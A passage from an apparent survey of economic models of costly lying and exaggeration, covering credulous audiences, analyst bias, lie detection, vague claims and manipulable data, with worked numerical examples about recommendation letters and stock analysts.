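Chen and colleagues give a better reason. Equilibria that fail the condition don't survive even a very small cost of lying. They assume, as above, that better students never get lower claims and that higher claims never get lower offers. Suppose b = 0.10 and all professors make the same claim, so that the offer is always 0.50. If the shared claim is above 0, the professor with the worst student will claim 0 instead. This avoids the lying cost, and the offer can only fall, which suits a professor who wants an offer of 0.10. So the shared claim would have to be 0. But then the professor with the best student will claim 1, which is true, has no lying cost and can't lead to a lower offer. Babbling therefore can't be an equilibrium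 for any positive k, or the limit of equilibria as k goes to zero.

The argument for equilibria with several intervals repeats steps like these up the scale. It requires only that the cost of a lie rises with its size, so a cost proportional to that size would also work.

Other small changes to the cheap-talk model select the same equilibrium. One adds a small chance that the speaker is always honest and a small chance that the listener believes everything. Another adds a small budget for burning money and applies the Bernheim–Severinov test. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) shows that under the usual regularity condition only one equilibrium survives when players repeatedly discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and that players who keep adjusting to each other's behavior also reach it.

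All these results assume, in some form, that higher claims go with better states or better offers. Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether the condition can fail in the limit without this assumption. They report that in a version with finitely many states and messages, and some honest speakers and credulous listeners, every cheap-talk equilibrium can be the limit if better states are allowed to lead to lower claims.

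One argument avoids the assumption. Suppose a professor can prove that a student is no better than a certain rank, for instance by enclosing a failed exam. In any equilibrium that fails the condition, the professor with the worst student would use the proof, even though professors want employers to think more of their students. Without it, employers would group that student with much better ones and make an offer higher than even the professor wants. Equilibria that meet the condition are unaffected.

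### Asking for a letter or handing over the decision

Instead of reading a letter, an employer could let the professor choose the job. The professor would choose a level that is b too high for each student, so the employer's loss would be b². The employer would give up control, but the choice would use everything the professor knows. Wouter Dessein compared these options in 2002 for a manager and a better-informed subordinate, and found that delegation is better than cheap talk unless the conflict of interest is large. In the standard example, delegation is better whenever cheap talk can convey any information.

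Kartik shows that a moderate lying cost reverses this. When b = 0.10, the employer's loss is 0.010 under delegation and 0.031 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. With k = 0.10, the loss from relying on the letter is 0.013, which is much better than cheap talk but still worse than delegation. With k = 0.25, it falls to 0.0045, less than half the loss from delegation.

Only the case of a very small bias needs proof, since both options are then nearly perfect and the question is which loss shrinks faster. The loss from delegation is b². With a letter and a single pool, the employer makes mistakes only about students in the pool, and the pool can't be longer than 4b. If it were, its average student would be more than 2b better than the one at the cutoff. The professor at the cutoff, who wants an offer only b above the truth, would then get one more than b above what they want and also incur a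 higher lying cost.

A pool of length L causes an average loss of L³/12, so the employer loses at most (4b)³/12, or about 5.3b³. This is less than b² whenever b is below 3/16. The bound holds whenever k is at least 1/4, because a single-pool equilibrium then always exists.

For biases between 3/16 and about 0.29, Kartik proves that the letter is better once k is large enough, and his numerical calculations indicate that a k of 1/4 is enough there too. When the bias is above about 0.29, the employer is better off learning nothing and offering every student 0.50 than letting the professor decide.

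These thresholds come from one example, with equally likely states and squared losses, and Kartik doesn't claim that they hold generally. The comparison also leaves out a third option, limiting what the speaker knows. Maxim Ivanov showed in 2007 that a decision-maker who faces cheap talk can do better by restricting the precision of the speaker's information than by listening or delegating. If lying were infinitely costly, the restriction would only destroy information the speaker would have revealed. Kartik leaves open whether the restriction is worthwhile at intermediate lying costs.

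## Who is deceived by inflated language?

A rational listener who knows the speaker's bias and lying cost makes no systematic mistake. An investor who knows that analysts add $1 subtracts $1. When professors give the same recommendation to students of differing ability, an employer can't tell those students apart. The employer's offers are too high for the weaker students and too low for the stronger ones, but correct on average.

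A credulous listener always errs in the same direction. Suppose that a few credulous investors, too few to affect what analysts write, read the claims from the earlier example with b = 1. They overestimate every valuable share by about $1 when k = 1 and by about $4 when k = 0.25. A heavier penalty therefore reduces credulous investors' errors, even though it gave the rational investor in that example no new information.

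When credulous listeners are numerous enough for the speaker to care about them, they also change what the speaker claims.

### Credulity as a lying cost

Kartik and colleagues consider an analyst who addresses a whole market and can lie for free. She cares only about investors' average estimate, which she wants to be b dollars above the true value, t. A fraction q of investors are credulous and take her claim, m, at face value. The others know how she chooses her claims and work out t. The average estimate is therefore

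(1 − q)t + qm

The analyst gets exactly what she wants when this equals t + b, which gives

m = t + b/q

With b = 1 and q = 0.1, an analyst claims that a share worth $20 is worth $30. One investor in ten believes her and the other nine estimate $20, so the average estimate is $21. She misleads each credulous investor by $10 to raise the average by $1.

She has no reason to claim anything else. If she claimed $31, the credulous investors would believe it, the others would infer that the share was worth $21, and the average would be $22, a dollar higher than she wants. If she honestly claimed $20, nine investors in ten would infer that the share was worth $10, and the average would fall to $11.

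In the cheap-talk version of this example, analysts added more, investors subtracted more, and the process never settled. Credulous investors stop this escalation because they subtract nothing. Once claims are high enough, these investors' overestimates alone raise the average by b, and any further exaggeration would raise it too far. Kartik and colleagues prove that no other smooth rule assigning higher claims to better states can be an equilibrium.

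Discounting claims by a fixed rule doesn't protect investors. Suppose the credulous tenth of the market cuts every claim in half. The analyst then claims that the $20 share is worth $60, and these investors still estimate $30. Whatever their rule, she raises her claim until their error is b/q, provided a high enough claim can move them that far.

### Educating part of the audience

The error b/q grows as q shrinks, so teaching most investors to discount claims increases the losses of those who haven't learned to. The table shows this for b = 1, with an investor's loss equal to the squared error.

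| Credulous share of investors | Error of each credulous investor | Loss of each credulous investor | Average loss over all investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | $2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | $10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | $100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The average error is $1 in every row because that is the error the analyst wants, so the analyst never loses anything. Educating some investors concentrates the error on the rest, which raises the average loss because loss grows faster than the error. Each investor who learns to discount the exaggeration still benefits, because they avoid the loss entirely.

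The last row is hard to believe because it requires someone to accept a claim of $120 for a $20 share. The model assumes that credulous investors stay credulous however large the claim. If outlandish claims made them suspicious, the exaggeration would have to stop earlier. The formula also works only if claims have room to rise.

### One listener who may be credulous

Now suppose the analyst writes to a single investor, who is credulous with probability q. She can no longer average one investor's overestimate against another's underestimate, since only one of them will occur. Her expected payoff is

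−(1 − q)(rational estimate − t − b)² − q(m − t − b)²

If the true value has no lower limit, this payoff leads to the same exaggeration, b/q, as before, but the analyst is much worse off. With b = 1 and q = 0.1, the investor's estimate has a 90% chance of being $1 below what the analyst wants and a 10% chance of being $9 above it. Her expected loss is 0.9 + 8.1 = 9, whereas in the market it was zero. In general, the expected loss is b²(1/q − 1), which falls as q rises, so this analyst would like investors to be more credulous.

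Here the credulous investor acts more literally as a penalty. Each extra dollar in the claim would bring the rational investor's estimate closer to the analyst's ideal, but would push the credulous investor's estimate, already above that ideal, further away. The analyst stops raising the claim where the two effects balance.

Kartik shows that this is a lying-cost model in disguise. Dividing the payoff by 1 − q, which doesn't affect the analyst's choices, turns it into

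−(rational estimate − t − b)² − k(m − t − b)², where k = q/(1 − q)

An even chance that the investor is credulous corresponds to k = 1, and a one-in-ten chance to k = 1/9. This payoff differs from the earlier one only in that the claim with the lowest penalty is now t + b instead of the truth, because t + b makes a credulous investor do what the analyst wants. The analyst goes beyond t + b by b/k. With q = 0.1, that is $9, and adding b, which is $1, gives the same $10 as b/q.

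This difference matters when k is large. A heavy penalty for lying brings claims close to the truth, but an investor who is almost certainly credulous brings them only to t + b. Credulity therefore limits exaggeration but never makes an honest claim optimal.

Kartik and colleagues point out that the analyst only has to think the investor is credulous for any of this to happen. If she is wrong, she exaggerates without deceiving anyone.

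### Credulous employers and a ceiling on claims

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, put an upper limit on the state and the claim, and find an equilibrium that resembles Kartik's for lying costs. Professors with students below a cutoff exaggerate by b/q and reveal the student's rank to a rational employer, while those with students above it pool on claims at or very near the top. There is one pool when q is above 1/4, two when q is between 1/12 and 1/4, and more when q is smaller. Such an equilibrium exists if b is small enough relative to q and the length of the scale.

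The next table applies their formulas to letters with b = 0.10 and ranks from 0 to 1. As before, an employer's loss is the average squared difference between the offer and the true rank.

| Chance that the employer is credulous | Exaggeration below the cutoff | Cutoff | Credulous employer's loss | Rational employer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
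| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.087 | 0.004 |

Credulous employers again do worse when there are fewer of them. In the last row, they would do slightly better if they ignored the letters and offered every student 0.50, which would give them a loss of 0.083.

Unlike in the market without a ceiling, educating other employers now raises the loss of rational employers too, because the pool of students they can't tell apart grows to cover a wider range. If every employer becomes rational, the game turns into cheap talk, with a loss of 0.031 at best, more than three times the loss when every employer believes everything. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that a listener always does better in a wholly credulous population than in a wholly rational one. Credulous employers in effect delegate the choice to the professor, which in this example is better than relying on cheap talk.

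These conclusions assume that professors and employers settle on the equilibrium with exaggeration. Ottaviani and Squintani find that the cheap-talk outcomes are also possible when q is small enough. With b = 0.10, professors could write "0.15" about every student below 0.30 and "0.65" about the others. Credulous and rational employers would then make the same offers, which would be right on average. But rational employers would have to respond to "0.16" with an offer *below* 0.15 to keep professors from writing it. Ottaviani and Squintani regard this response as somewhat implausible, which is a fair reason to prefer the equilibrium with exaggeration but doesn't rule out the cheap-talk one.

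### Separating analysts from bankers

Both papers conclude from the audience's credulity that regulators can require a barrier between a bank's research and its investment banking, to stop banks from flattering the companies they want as clients. The industry calls this barrier a "Chinese wall".

Kartik and colleagues observe that in the standard cheap-talk model, regulators have no reason to require the wall. If all investors are rational, the bias makes reports less informative but never raises the average estimate, so the bank would gain from removing the bias and could be left to build the wall on its own. When some investors are credulous, the bank profits from misleading them and may not give that up voluntarily. A compulsory wall would protect those investors without harming the rational ones, who can decode the reports anyway.

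When claims have an upper limit, the case for separating experts from interest groups is stronger, because a smaller bias also widens the range of states that rational listeners can identify. This is why Ottaviani and Squintani prefer such separation to teaching audiences to be suspicious.

The argument depends on how many investors are credulous and on whose opinion the bank cares about. A bank with truthful research would have a loss of b², because every estimate would be b below its ideal. If the bank cares about the market's average estimate, biased research reduces that loss to zero, so it will resist the wall however few credulous investors there are. But if it is writing to one investor, who is credulous with probability q, its loss from biased research is b²(1/q − 1). When q is below 1/2, this exceeds b², and the bank would choose honest research if it could commit to it. The case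 for compelling banks to adopt the wall is therefore strongest for reports published to a whole market. It also requires some real investors to be credulous, and both trading records and experiments provide evidence that some are.

### Speakers who are always honest

If some speakers always tell the truth, even a rational listener can misjudge individuals. Suppose half of all analysts report a share's true value, the other half add $2 to it, and investors can't tell which is which. If all values are equally likely over a wide range, a claim of $20 is as likely to come from an honest analyst with a $20 share as from a dishonest one with an $18 share, so investors estimate $19. They are right on average, but they undervalue the honest analyst's share by $1 and overvalue the dishonest one's by $1. A dishonest analyst with a bias of $1 gets exactly the estimate she wants, at the honest analyst's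 expense.

This arithmetic holds only if half of the analysts making each claim are honest. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Blanes in which the true state follows a bell curve and the speaker may be either honest or strategic. Because very high states are rare, listeners doubt the speaker's honesty more as the claim gets higher, and they can work out the true state from a strategic speaker's claim only below a certain threshold.

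In a related 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken, the other kind of speaker is unbiased but still strategic. Analysts fully reveal low states when the possible bias is small, because a biased analyst does not want to imitate someone who admits that a share is bad. Biased analysts are more optimistic than unbiased ones in this model, but the average recommendation is not too high. Kartik and colleagues point out that their model can also explain why recommendations are too optimistic on average.

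*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) models communication between a speaker who may be honest and a listener who may be credulous. Strategic speakers exaggerate, rational listeners are skeptical, and claims cluster. A rational listener may also respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. For example, an employer reading recommendation letters might offer 0.85 after a claim of 0.90 but only 0.80 after a claim of 1, if honest professors write a larger share of the letters with a claim of 0.90 than of those with a claim of 1. A strategic professor might still claim 1 because the employer may be credulous and offer more. As honest speakers and credulous listeners both become very rare, strategic speakers use only the highest claims.

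### Two speakers with opposite aims

A listener who can't trust one speaker might also consult that speaker's opponent. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two speakers who both know the state, want opposite decisions, and have lying costs that grow with the size of the misstatement. The listener is rational and has two options. For example, suppose an investor is deciding whether to buy a share at a given price. An analyst wants the investor to buy, while a short-seller, who profits if the price falls, doesn't. Each states how far the share's value is above or below the price, without seeing the other's claim.

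Universal honesty isn't an equilibrium here either. If the share were worth a cent less than its price, the analyst could claim it was worth a cent more, at almost no cost. If it were worth a cent more, the short-seller could claim it was worth a cent less, also at almost no cost. The investor would see the same two contradictory claims in both cases, and however the investor responded, either the analyst or the short-seller would gain by lying.

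Ignoring both speakers isn't an equilibrium either. The speakers would then gain nothing by lying, so both would tell the truth to avoid the cost of lying, and the investor would benefit from listening.

Vaccari finds equilibria in which the investor always makes the right decision, but they depend on strange inferences. In one, the short-seller is always truthful, and whenever the share is worth buying, the analyst makes a claim too high to be worth making about a bad share. If the analyst instead told the truth about a share worth 50 cents more than its price, both speakers would say "50 cents above". The analyst keeps exaggerating only if the investor would conclude from this agreement that the share is probably a bad buy. Vaccari shows that every equilibrium in which the investor always decides correctly fails two standard tests for such inferences.

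In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, the analyst and the short-seller both choose at random between the truth and lies of various sizes. If the two are evenly matched and their claims conflict, the investor follows whichever claim is further from the price. The next table applies Vaccari's formulas to an example in which the lying cost is the square of the misstatement. If the share is worth d dollars more than its price, a purchase is worth 5 + d to the analyst and costs the short-seller 5 − d.

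| Value above price | Analyst tells the truth | Short-seller tells the truth | Investor wrongly declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 5% | 46% | 31% |
| $0.50 | 22% | 77% | 16% |
| $0.75 | 53% | 95% | 5% |
| $1 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When the share is a good buy, the analyst lies more often than the short-seller, even though the truth favors the analyst. An honest claim of "50 cents above" would lose to any lie the short-seller might tell, because those lies all put the value more than 50 cents below the price. The analyst exaggerates to avoid losing this way. The short-seller lies less often because a lie has to put the value below the price, and further from it than the analyst's claim. When the share is a bad buy, the roles are reversed.

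Whenever the short-seller admits that the share is worth buying, the investor learns its exact value from that claim, even if the analyst has exaggerated, so the third column also gives the chance that the investor learns the truth. That chance is 100% when the share is worth $1 more than its price, because a successful lie would have to put the value at least $1 below the price. Such a misstatement of at least $2 would have a cost of at least 4, which is the most the short-seller could gain. More generally, Vaccari finds that the listener is more likely to learn the truth the further the state is from the point where the listener would be indifferent. Mistakes are therefore most common near that point, where they matter least.

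Competition between speakers is not always the best way to get at the truth. Shin showed in 1998 that if evidence is fully verifiable, a court learns more from the opposing parties than from a judge's investigation. He suspected that this depended on neither party being able to falsify anything. Vaccari confirms this suspicion by showing that the judge's investigation can be better when the parties can misreport at a cost.

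## How does the form of the penalty change what is said?

The exaggeration in the earlier examples depends on the first small lie carrying almost no penalty. If the penalty is steep enough from the first cent, the analyst tells the truth. She may tell the truth even without a fine, if the listener has some chance of noticing a lie and reacts badly enough to it.

### Smooth, proportional and flat penalties

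Suppose a regulator detects an overstatement of x dollars with probability p(x) and then imposes a fine of F(x). The expected penalty is

P(x) = p(x) · F(x)

Both factors can depend on x, since big misstatements are easier to notice and regulators usually punish them more heavily. The table shows three forms of penalty that result from different combinations of these factors, with fines in the same units as the analyst's losses.

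| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected penalty | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per dollar of overstatement | 10 per dollar | x² | smooth |
| 10% | 10 per dollar | x | proportional |
| 10% | 10 for any false claim | 1 | flat |

The first row is the penalty from the earlier examples with k = 1. This penalty applies only up to $10, where detection becomes certain.

A fine that rises more than proportionally doesn't by itself guarantee exaggeration. With a 10% chance of detection and a fine of 20x + 10x², the expected penalty is 2x + x², so the analyst expects to pay at least 2 per dollar from the first cent. Kartik excludes such penalties by requiring the cost function to be smooth. A smooth function with its lowest point at the truth has to be flat there, so the expected penalty for the smallest lies is almost zero.

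To compare the three forms, suppose the investor believes every claim. An honest analyst has a loss of b². Exaggerating by x reduces this to (b − x)², a gain of

2bx − x²

The gain is largest at x = b, where it equals b², and it falls back to zero at x = 2b. Honesty is the analyst's best choice only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain for every possible x.

A smooth penalty of kx² never meets this condition, however large k is. A proportional penalty of kx meets it if k is at least 2b, because k must be at least 2b − x for every x above zero. With a smaller k, the analyst exaggerates by b − k/2.

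She tells the truth if a flat penalty is at least b², the most she can gain by lying. If the penalty is smaller, she exaggerates by the full b, because the penalty is the same for a big lie as for a small one.

The next table gives the analyst's best exaggeration when b = 1. In each row, the three penalties are equal for an exaggeration of $1.

| Expected penalty for a $1 exaggeration | Smooth | Proportional | Flat |
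|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.67 | $0.75 | $1 |
| 1.5 | $0.40 | $0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $0.20 | 0 | 0 |

When penalties are weak, the smooth form leaves the least exaggeration, but it is the only form that never eliminates it. Under the flat form, a small difference in bias can determine whether an analyst exaggerates at all. A flat penalty of 1 keeps an analyst with a bias of 90 cents honest but has no effect on one with a bias of $1.10, who exaggerates by the full $1.10. Under a proportional penalty of 1 per dollar, the same two analysts would exaggerate by 40 and 60 cents, respectively.

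The conditions for honesty stay the same when investors are rational. If analysts tell the truth, rational investors have no exaggeration to subtract, so they take claims at face value. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium when a proportional penalty is at least 2b per unit, or when a flat penalty is at least b².

A penalty per unit of exaggeration can keep claims truthful even when they have an upper limit. If b = 0.10 and the penalty is 0.20 per unit, no professor needs to claim more than the truth, so the limit doesn't constrain anyone and the employer learns every student's rank. Kartik's proof that full separation is impossible with an upper limit relies on the lying cost being smooth.

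When the penalty is too weak for honesty, rational investors make exaggeration worse. With b = 1 and a proportional penalty of 1 per dollar, there is an equilibrium in which analysts claim twice the true value and investors halve every claim. An analyst claims $40 for a $20 share and $200 for a $100 share. Under the smooth penalty, exaggeration levels off near b/k because each further dollar adds a larger penalty than the last. Under the proportional penalty, each further dollar adds the same penalty, and analysts stop only because an extra dollar in the claim raises investors' estimate by just 50 cents. In general, claims in this equilibrium are 2b/k times the true value.

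With a flat penalty below b², investors can't learn every share's value. If they could, any analyst could copy the claim made for a share worth b dollars more. She would get the estimate she wants, which is worth b² to her, and pay a smaller penalty.

### Fines for honest speakers

Suppose that, on top of its normal checks, a regulator mistakenly fines a random 10% of all claims, true or false, and that the fine is 5. This adds 0.5 to the expected penalty for every claim the analyst could make. Because the increase is the same for every claim, it doesn't change which one is best for her. Analysts who still publish exaggerate as much as before, though some may decide that publishing is no longer worthwhile.

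The result depends on false alarms raising the expected penalty for liars too. Suppose the regulator imposes a flat fine of 2 and catches 60% of lies. The expected penalty for lying is then 1.2, enough to keep an analyst with a bias of $1 honest. If the regulator starts to fine 20% of honest claims but catches no more lies than before, she expects to pay 0.4 even when she is honest. Lying then adds only 0.8 to her expected penalty, so she exaggerates by $1.

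False alarms that are more frequent for higher claims penalize those claims even when they are true. Suppose each extra dollar in a claim adds s to the expected penalty, whatever the share is really worth. Under the smooth penalty, exaggeration in high states then approaches (b − s/2)/k instead of b/k. It disappears if s equals 2b, and with a larger s analysts would understate the share's value. Errors in measuring the true value can instead turn a penalty that starts steeply into a smooth one.

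### When getting caught is the only penalty

In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) removes the fine. In his model, adapted here to letters, an employer who reads a false claim learns with probability p that it is false, but not what the truth is. The professor suffers only if the employer reacts by making a worse offer. Balbuzanov remarks that this can be seen as deriving the cost of lying instead of assuming it.

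The resulting penalty is closer to flat than smooth, because the employer is as likely to notice a tiny lie as a huge one. Universal honesty is therefore possible, and even a low chance of detection can be enough. Suppose b = 0.10, p = 5%, and a professor whose student is at 0.375 considers claiming 0.50. If the professor is honest, the offer is 0.375 and the professor's loss is 0.010. If the professor lies, there is a 95% chance that the offer is 0.50, very close to the 0.475 the professor wants. But if the employer notices the lie, assumes the worst and offers 0, the loss is 0.226. The average loss from lying is 0.012, so the professor does better by telling the truth.

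For this bias, Balbuzanov's formula implies that honesty by every professor can be an equilibrium when p is between about 4% and 98%. When the bias b is 0.20, the range shrinks to between 20% and 87%. When the bias is above 1/4, no imperfect detector can make honesty by every professor an equilibrium.

The upper end of these ranges is strange because a 99% chance of detection can be worse for the employer than a 50% chance. The problem starts with low claims. Suppose b = 0.10 and the professor with the worst student claims 0.15. If the employer catches this lie and offers 0, the professor loses nothing, because honesty also leads to an offer of 0. To deter the lie, the employer has to respond with an offer that is far too high, such as 1. But a professor whose student is at 0.89 wants an offer of 0.99. When p is 99%, this professor does better by claiming 0.15 and hoping to be caught than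 by telling the truth.

Honesty at lower values of p also depends on employers answering certain false claims of weakness with an excellent offer. They never have to make this offer, because nobody lies in this equilibrium, but most employers wouldn't react this way. Balbuzanov suggests that an employer may be able to distinguish a lie meant to be noticed from one meant to mislead. The employer could then answer every obvious lie with the worst offer, and high detection rates would no longer be a problem.

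### Weak candidates who pose as strong ones

Balbuzanov's professors don't want offers far above what their students deserve. If professors always want the highest possible offer and detection is imperfect, they can't all be honest in equilibrium, because the professor with the worst student has nothing to lose by lying. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes a 2018 model of this case by Dziuda and Salas. Under certain restrictions on how listeners interpret unexpected messages, the model has a single equilibrium with two cutoffs. Speakers below the lower cutoff falsely claim to be above the upper one, and everyone else tells the truth.

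The table works out this equilibrium for recommendation letters, with equally likely ranks and professors who care only about the average offer.

| Chance of detecting a lie | Professors lie about students | Employer learns the exact rank | Offer after an undetected high claim | Employer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.47 | from 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.076 |
| 50% | below 0.40 | from 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.059 |
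| 80% | below 0.25 | from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.026 |
| 95% | below 0.09 | from 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

In the second row, a professor with a student below 0.40 claims a rank above 0.60. Half the time the employer notices the lie, infers only that the student is below 0.40, and offers 0.20. Otherwise the employer offers 0.60, so lying leads to an average offer of 0.40. A professor whose student is at 0.50 does better by telling the truth and getting 0.50.

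The employer offers 0.60 in response to every undetected claim above 0.60, because liars favor the highest claims. A third of undetected letters that claim 0.80 are lies, and so are half of those that claim 1. The professor with the best student therefore gets an offer of only 0.60 despite telling the truth.

A smooth lying cost leads to a very different pattern, in which nearly every professor exaggerates and those with the weakest students exaggerate only a little. Here most professors are honest, but those with the weakest students tell enormous lies. Sadakane and Tam point out that the lies also have a different purpose, which is to let the liars hide among honest speakers. The listener can't tell liars from honest speakers without a successful check.

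In Sadakane and Tam's own model, the listener decides whether to pay for a check. Some lying then has to continue, because a listener who expected only the truth would never pay, and speakers would start lying again. When all states are equally likely, the best equilibrium for the listener is one where the listener checks high claims at random. What the listener learns from these checks is worth exactly what they cost, so the listener benefits only because the threat of a check keeps other speakers honest.

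They also find that, if both kinds of check cost the same, the listener does better to learn only that a claim is false than to learn the true state. An employer who discovers a student's true rank will make the same offer as if the professor had been honest, so the professor loses nothing by exaggerating. An employer who learns only that the letter is false will suspect that the student is one of the weakest, which deters professors with average students from lying.

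### Lying more because detection is better

Better detection can also encourage lying. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a speaker who commits to a reporting policy in advance, as a university department does when it adopts a known grading policy. The speaker pays no fine and minds getting caught only because of how it affects the listener.

Suppose 30 of a department's 100 students are good, and employers hire a student if the chance that the student is good is at least one half. The department describes all 30 good students and 30 weak ones as "good", since employers would stop hiring if it included any more weak students. If employers can detect a quarter of false descriptions, the same policy would leave a group with a higher share of good students than employers require. The department therefore describes 40 weak students as good. Employers detect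 10 of these and hire the other 30 along with the good students, so the outcome for both sides is the same as before.

In this example, the department can fully offset better detection until the detection rate reaches 4/7, at which point the department describes every weak student as good. Beyond that rate, better detection helps employers and hurts the department. Min and Ederer find that their main conclusions hold when the detector sometimes flags true statements, but that better detection can harm the listener if the speaker's commitment is only partly binding.

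The number of lies is a poor measure of how well detection works. In Min and Ederer's model, lying can increase even when detection leaves listeners no worse off, while in Dziuda and Salas's model, better detection reduces lying and helps the listener. Which result holds depends on whether the speaker can commit to a policy.

Speakers can also shift their exaggeration to whatever the listener can't check. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested this in a laboratory experiment. Each sender saw two numbers between 1 and 9 and wanted the receiver to accept. Accepting was the right choice for the receiver only if the numbers added up to at least 11. Senders could claim anything about both numbers, but the receiver would see one of them.

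When senders chose which number to show, they typically showed the higher one and inflated the other. For instance, a sender with an 8 and a 2 could show the 8 and claim that the 2 was at least a 3. Receivers earned about as much when senders chose the number to show as when receivers chose the number to check.

### Silence and vague claims

Kartik's extended model lets professors avoid the penalty for lying by saying nothing or by writing something too vague to be false. He assumes, as is usual in models of verifiable disclosure, that professors always want the highest possible offer.

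Silence doesn't help a professor if employers respond to it with the offer for the worst student. Telling the exact truth incurs no more lying cost than silence and never leads to a lower offer. Professors can therefore keep making the same inflated claims as before. There is also an equilibrium in which every professor is silent and employers ignore anything a professor says, but Kartik notes that standard tests rule it out for any positive lying cost.

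Penalizing a vague claim requires a rule for how false it is. Kartik suggests judging a range by the point in it closest to the truth. If a student is at 0.47, "between 0.40 and 0.90" is true and carries no penalty, while "between 0.80 and 0.90" carries the same penalty as claiming 0.80. Employers respond to a range as if the professor had claimed its lowest point.

With b = 1 and k = 4, the professor of the student at 0.47 has these options:

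| Letter | Employer's offer | Lying cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Between 0.40 and 0.90" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "0.47" | 0.26 | 0 |
| "0.70" (close to the equilibrium claim) | 0.47 | about 0.22 |

Offers are lower than the claims because employers expect exaggeration. A true but vague letter leads to a lower offer than the precise truth, which in turn leads to a lower offer than the usual inflated claim. A false range is no better than a precise false claim, because "between 0.80 and 0.90" brings the same penalty and the same offer as "0.80", which the professor could have written instead.

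Vague language can even help the employer. Balbuzanov shows that it removes the upper limit on the detection probabilities that can keep everyone honest. With b = 0.10, any probability above about 4% is then enough. In his construction, professors give a wide range that starts at the student's true rank, and employers take the bottom of the range as the answer. A professor whose student is at 0.89 can no longer make a low claim in the hope that the employer will detect a lie, because a statement such as "between 0.15 and 0.95" is true of that student. The employer detects no lie and offers 0.15.

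All of these results depend on employers assuming the worst about vague claims. Suppose, in the example with b = 1 and k = 4, employers treat silence as uninformative and offer 0.50, but respond to other letters as before. Every professor with a student below about 0.61 would then stay silent, and those students' average rank is only 0.31.

If employers instead take a range to mean its midpoint, a professor doesn't need to lie. With b = 0.10 and a student at 0.70, the professor can write "between 0.70 and 0.90". The statement is true, so no penalty for lying applies, and the employer makes the offer the professor wants, 0.80. Raising k has no effect on this professor, even if lying becomes impossible.

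## What if the standard of truth is imprecise or the cost of lying is private?

Exaggeration does no harm to a rational listener who can predict it and subtract it. But if some analysts exaggerate more than others and investors can't tell which, investors can subtract only the average, and the differences between analysts become errors in investors' estimates. This can happen because speakers gain or lose different amounts by lying, and only they know how much. It can also happen because the standard that defines a lie is imprecise, so even a speaker who follows it exactly may mislead the listener.

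### Speakers with unknown motives

Fischer and Verrecchia introduced private motives in a 2000 model of company earnings. A manager can misreport earnings at a cost, and investors don't know how much the manager gains from a higher share price. They therefore can't fully correct for the misreporting, as Nguyen (2015) points out in *Reporting Bias*, a set of slides on the model.

The same idea works for analysts. Suppose an analyst's payoff is

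g · estimate − (claim − t)²/2

where g is what she gains from each extra dollar in investors' estimate. Investors know how g varies among analysts, but not its value for the analyst they are reading. If they raise their estimate by w dollars for each extra dollar in the claim, her best exaggeration is gw dollars. An analyst with a g of 2 adds twice as much as one with a g of 1. If g is negative, perhaps because her bank has bet against the share, she understates its value.

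When g is positive, dividing the payoff by g doesn't change the analyst's choices, so we can also read 1/g as her cost of lying. A high claim may therefore come from an analyst whose share is valuable, one who has a lot to gain, or one whose cost of lying is low. Investors can't recover both the share's value and g from a single claim.

To see how much they learn, suppose that share values have a standard deviation of $1, that g has a standard deviation of s, and that the two are unrelated. Claims then have a variance of 1 from true values and of s²w² from differences in exaggeration. The best weight for investors to give claims is the proportion of the total that comes from true values:

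w = 1/(1 + s²w²)

The weight w appears on both sides of the equation because analysts exaggerate more when investors respond more. If s is 1, w is 0.68. The variance that remains after investors read the claim is 1 − w, or 0.32. The variance would be 1 without the claim, and 0 if every analyst had the same g.

If every analyst gains twice as much from a higher estimate, s doubles, the weight falls to 0.50, and the remaining variance rises to 0.50. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that this is a general pattern, in which higher stakes make claims reveal less about what the speaker would have said without any incentive to exaggerate and more about the speaker's ability to game the system. When all analysts had the same known bias and claims had no upper limit, higher stakes increased exaggeration but didn't reduce what rational investors learned.

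A new audience can therefore harm an existing one. Suppose the analyst starts sending the same report to a second group of investors and gains as much from their estimate as from the first group's. Her stakes double, and the first group's remaining variance rises from 0.32 to 0.50, even though the share and the penalty stay the same.

### Promising to under-react

Investors in this example give claims the weight that is best for them, given how analysts behave. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, find that a listener would do better by committing to a lower weight in advance, so that speakers adjust to it.

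At the equilibrium weight, investors already use the claims as well as they can, so a slightly lower weight does them almost no harm. It also reduces exaggeration and the noise it adds to the claims, roughly in proportion to the change in weight. For a small enough reduction, the benefit exceeds the harm.

When s is 1, the best weight to commit to is 0.59. Analysts then exaggerate less, and a listener who made full use of their claims would have a remaining variance of 0.26 instead of 0.32. The committed listener makes less than full use of them, which adds 0.03, so the total loss, measured as the average squared error of the estimate, is 0.29. The table gives the same comparison for higher stakes.

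| s | Equilibrium weight | Loss in equilibrium | Best committed weight | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Giving claims too much weight is a much worse mistake. With s = 1, investors who subtract the average exaggeration but otherwise take claims at face value have a loss of 1, the same as if they had not read the reports.

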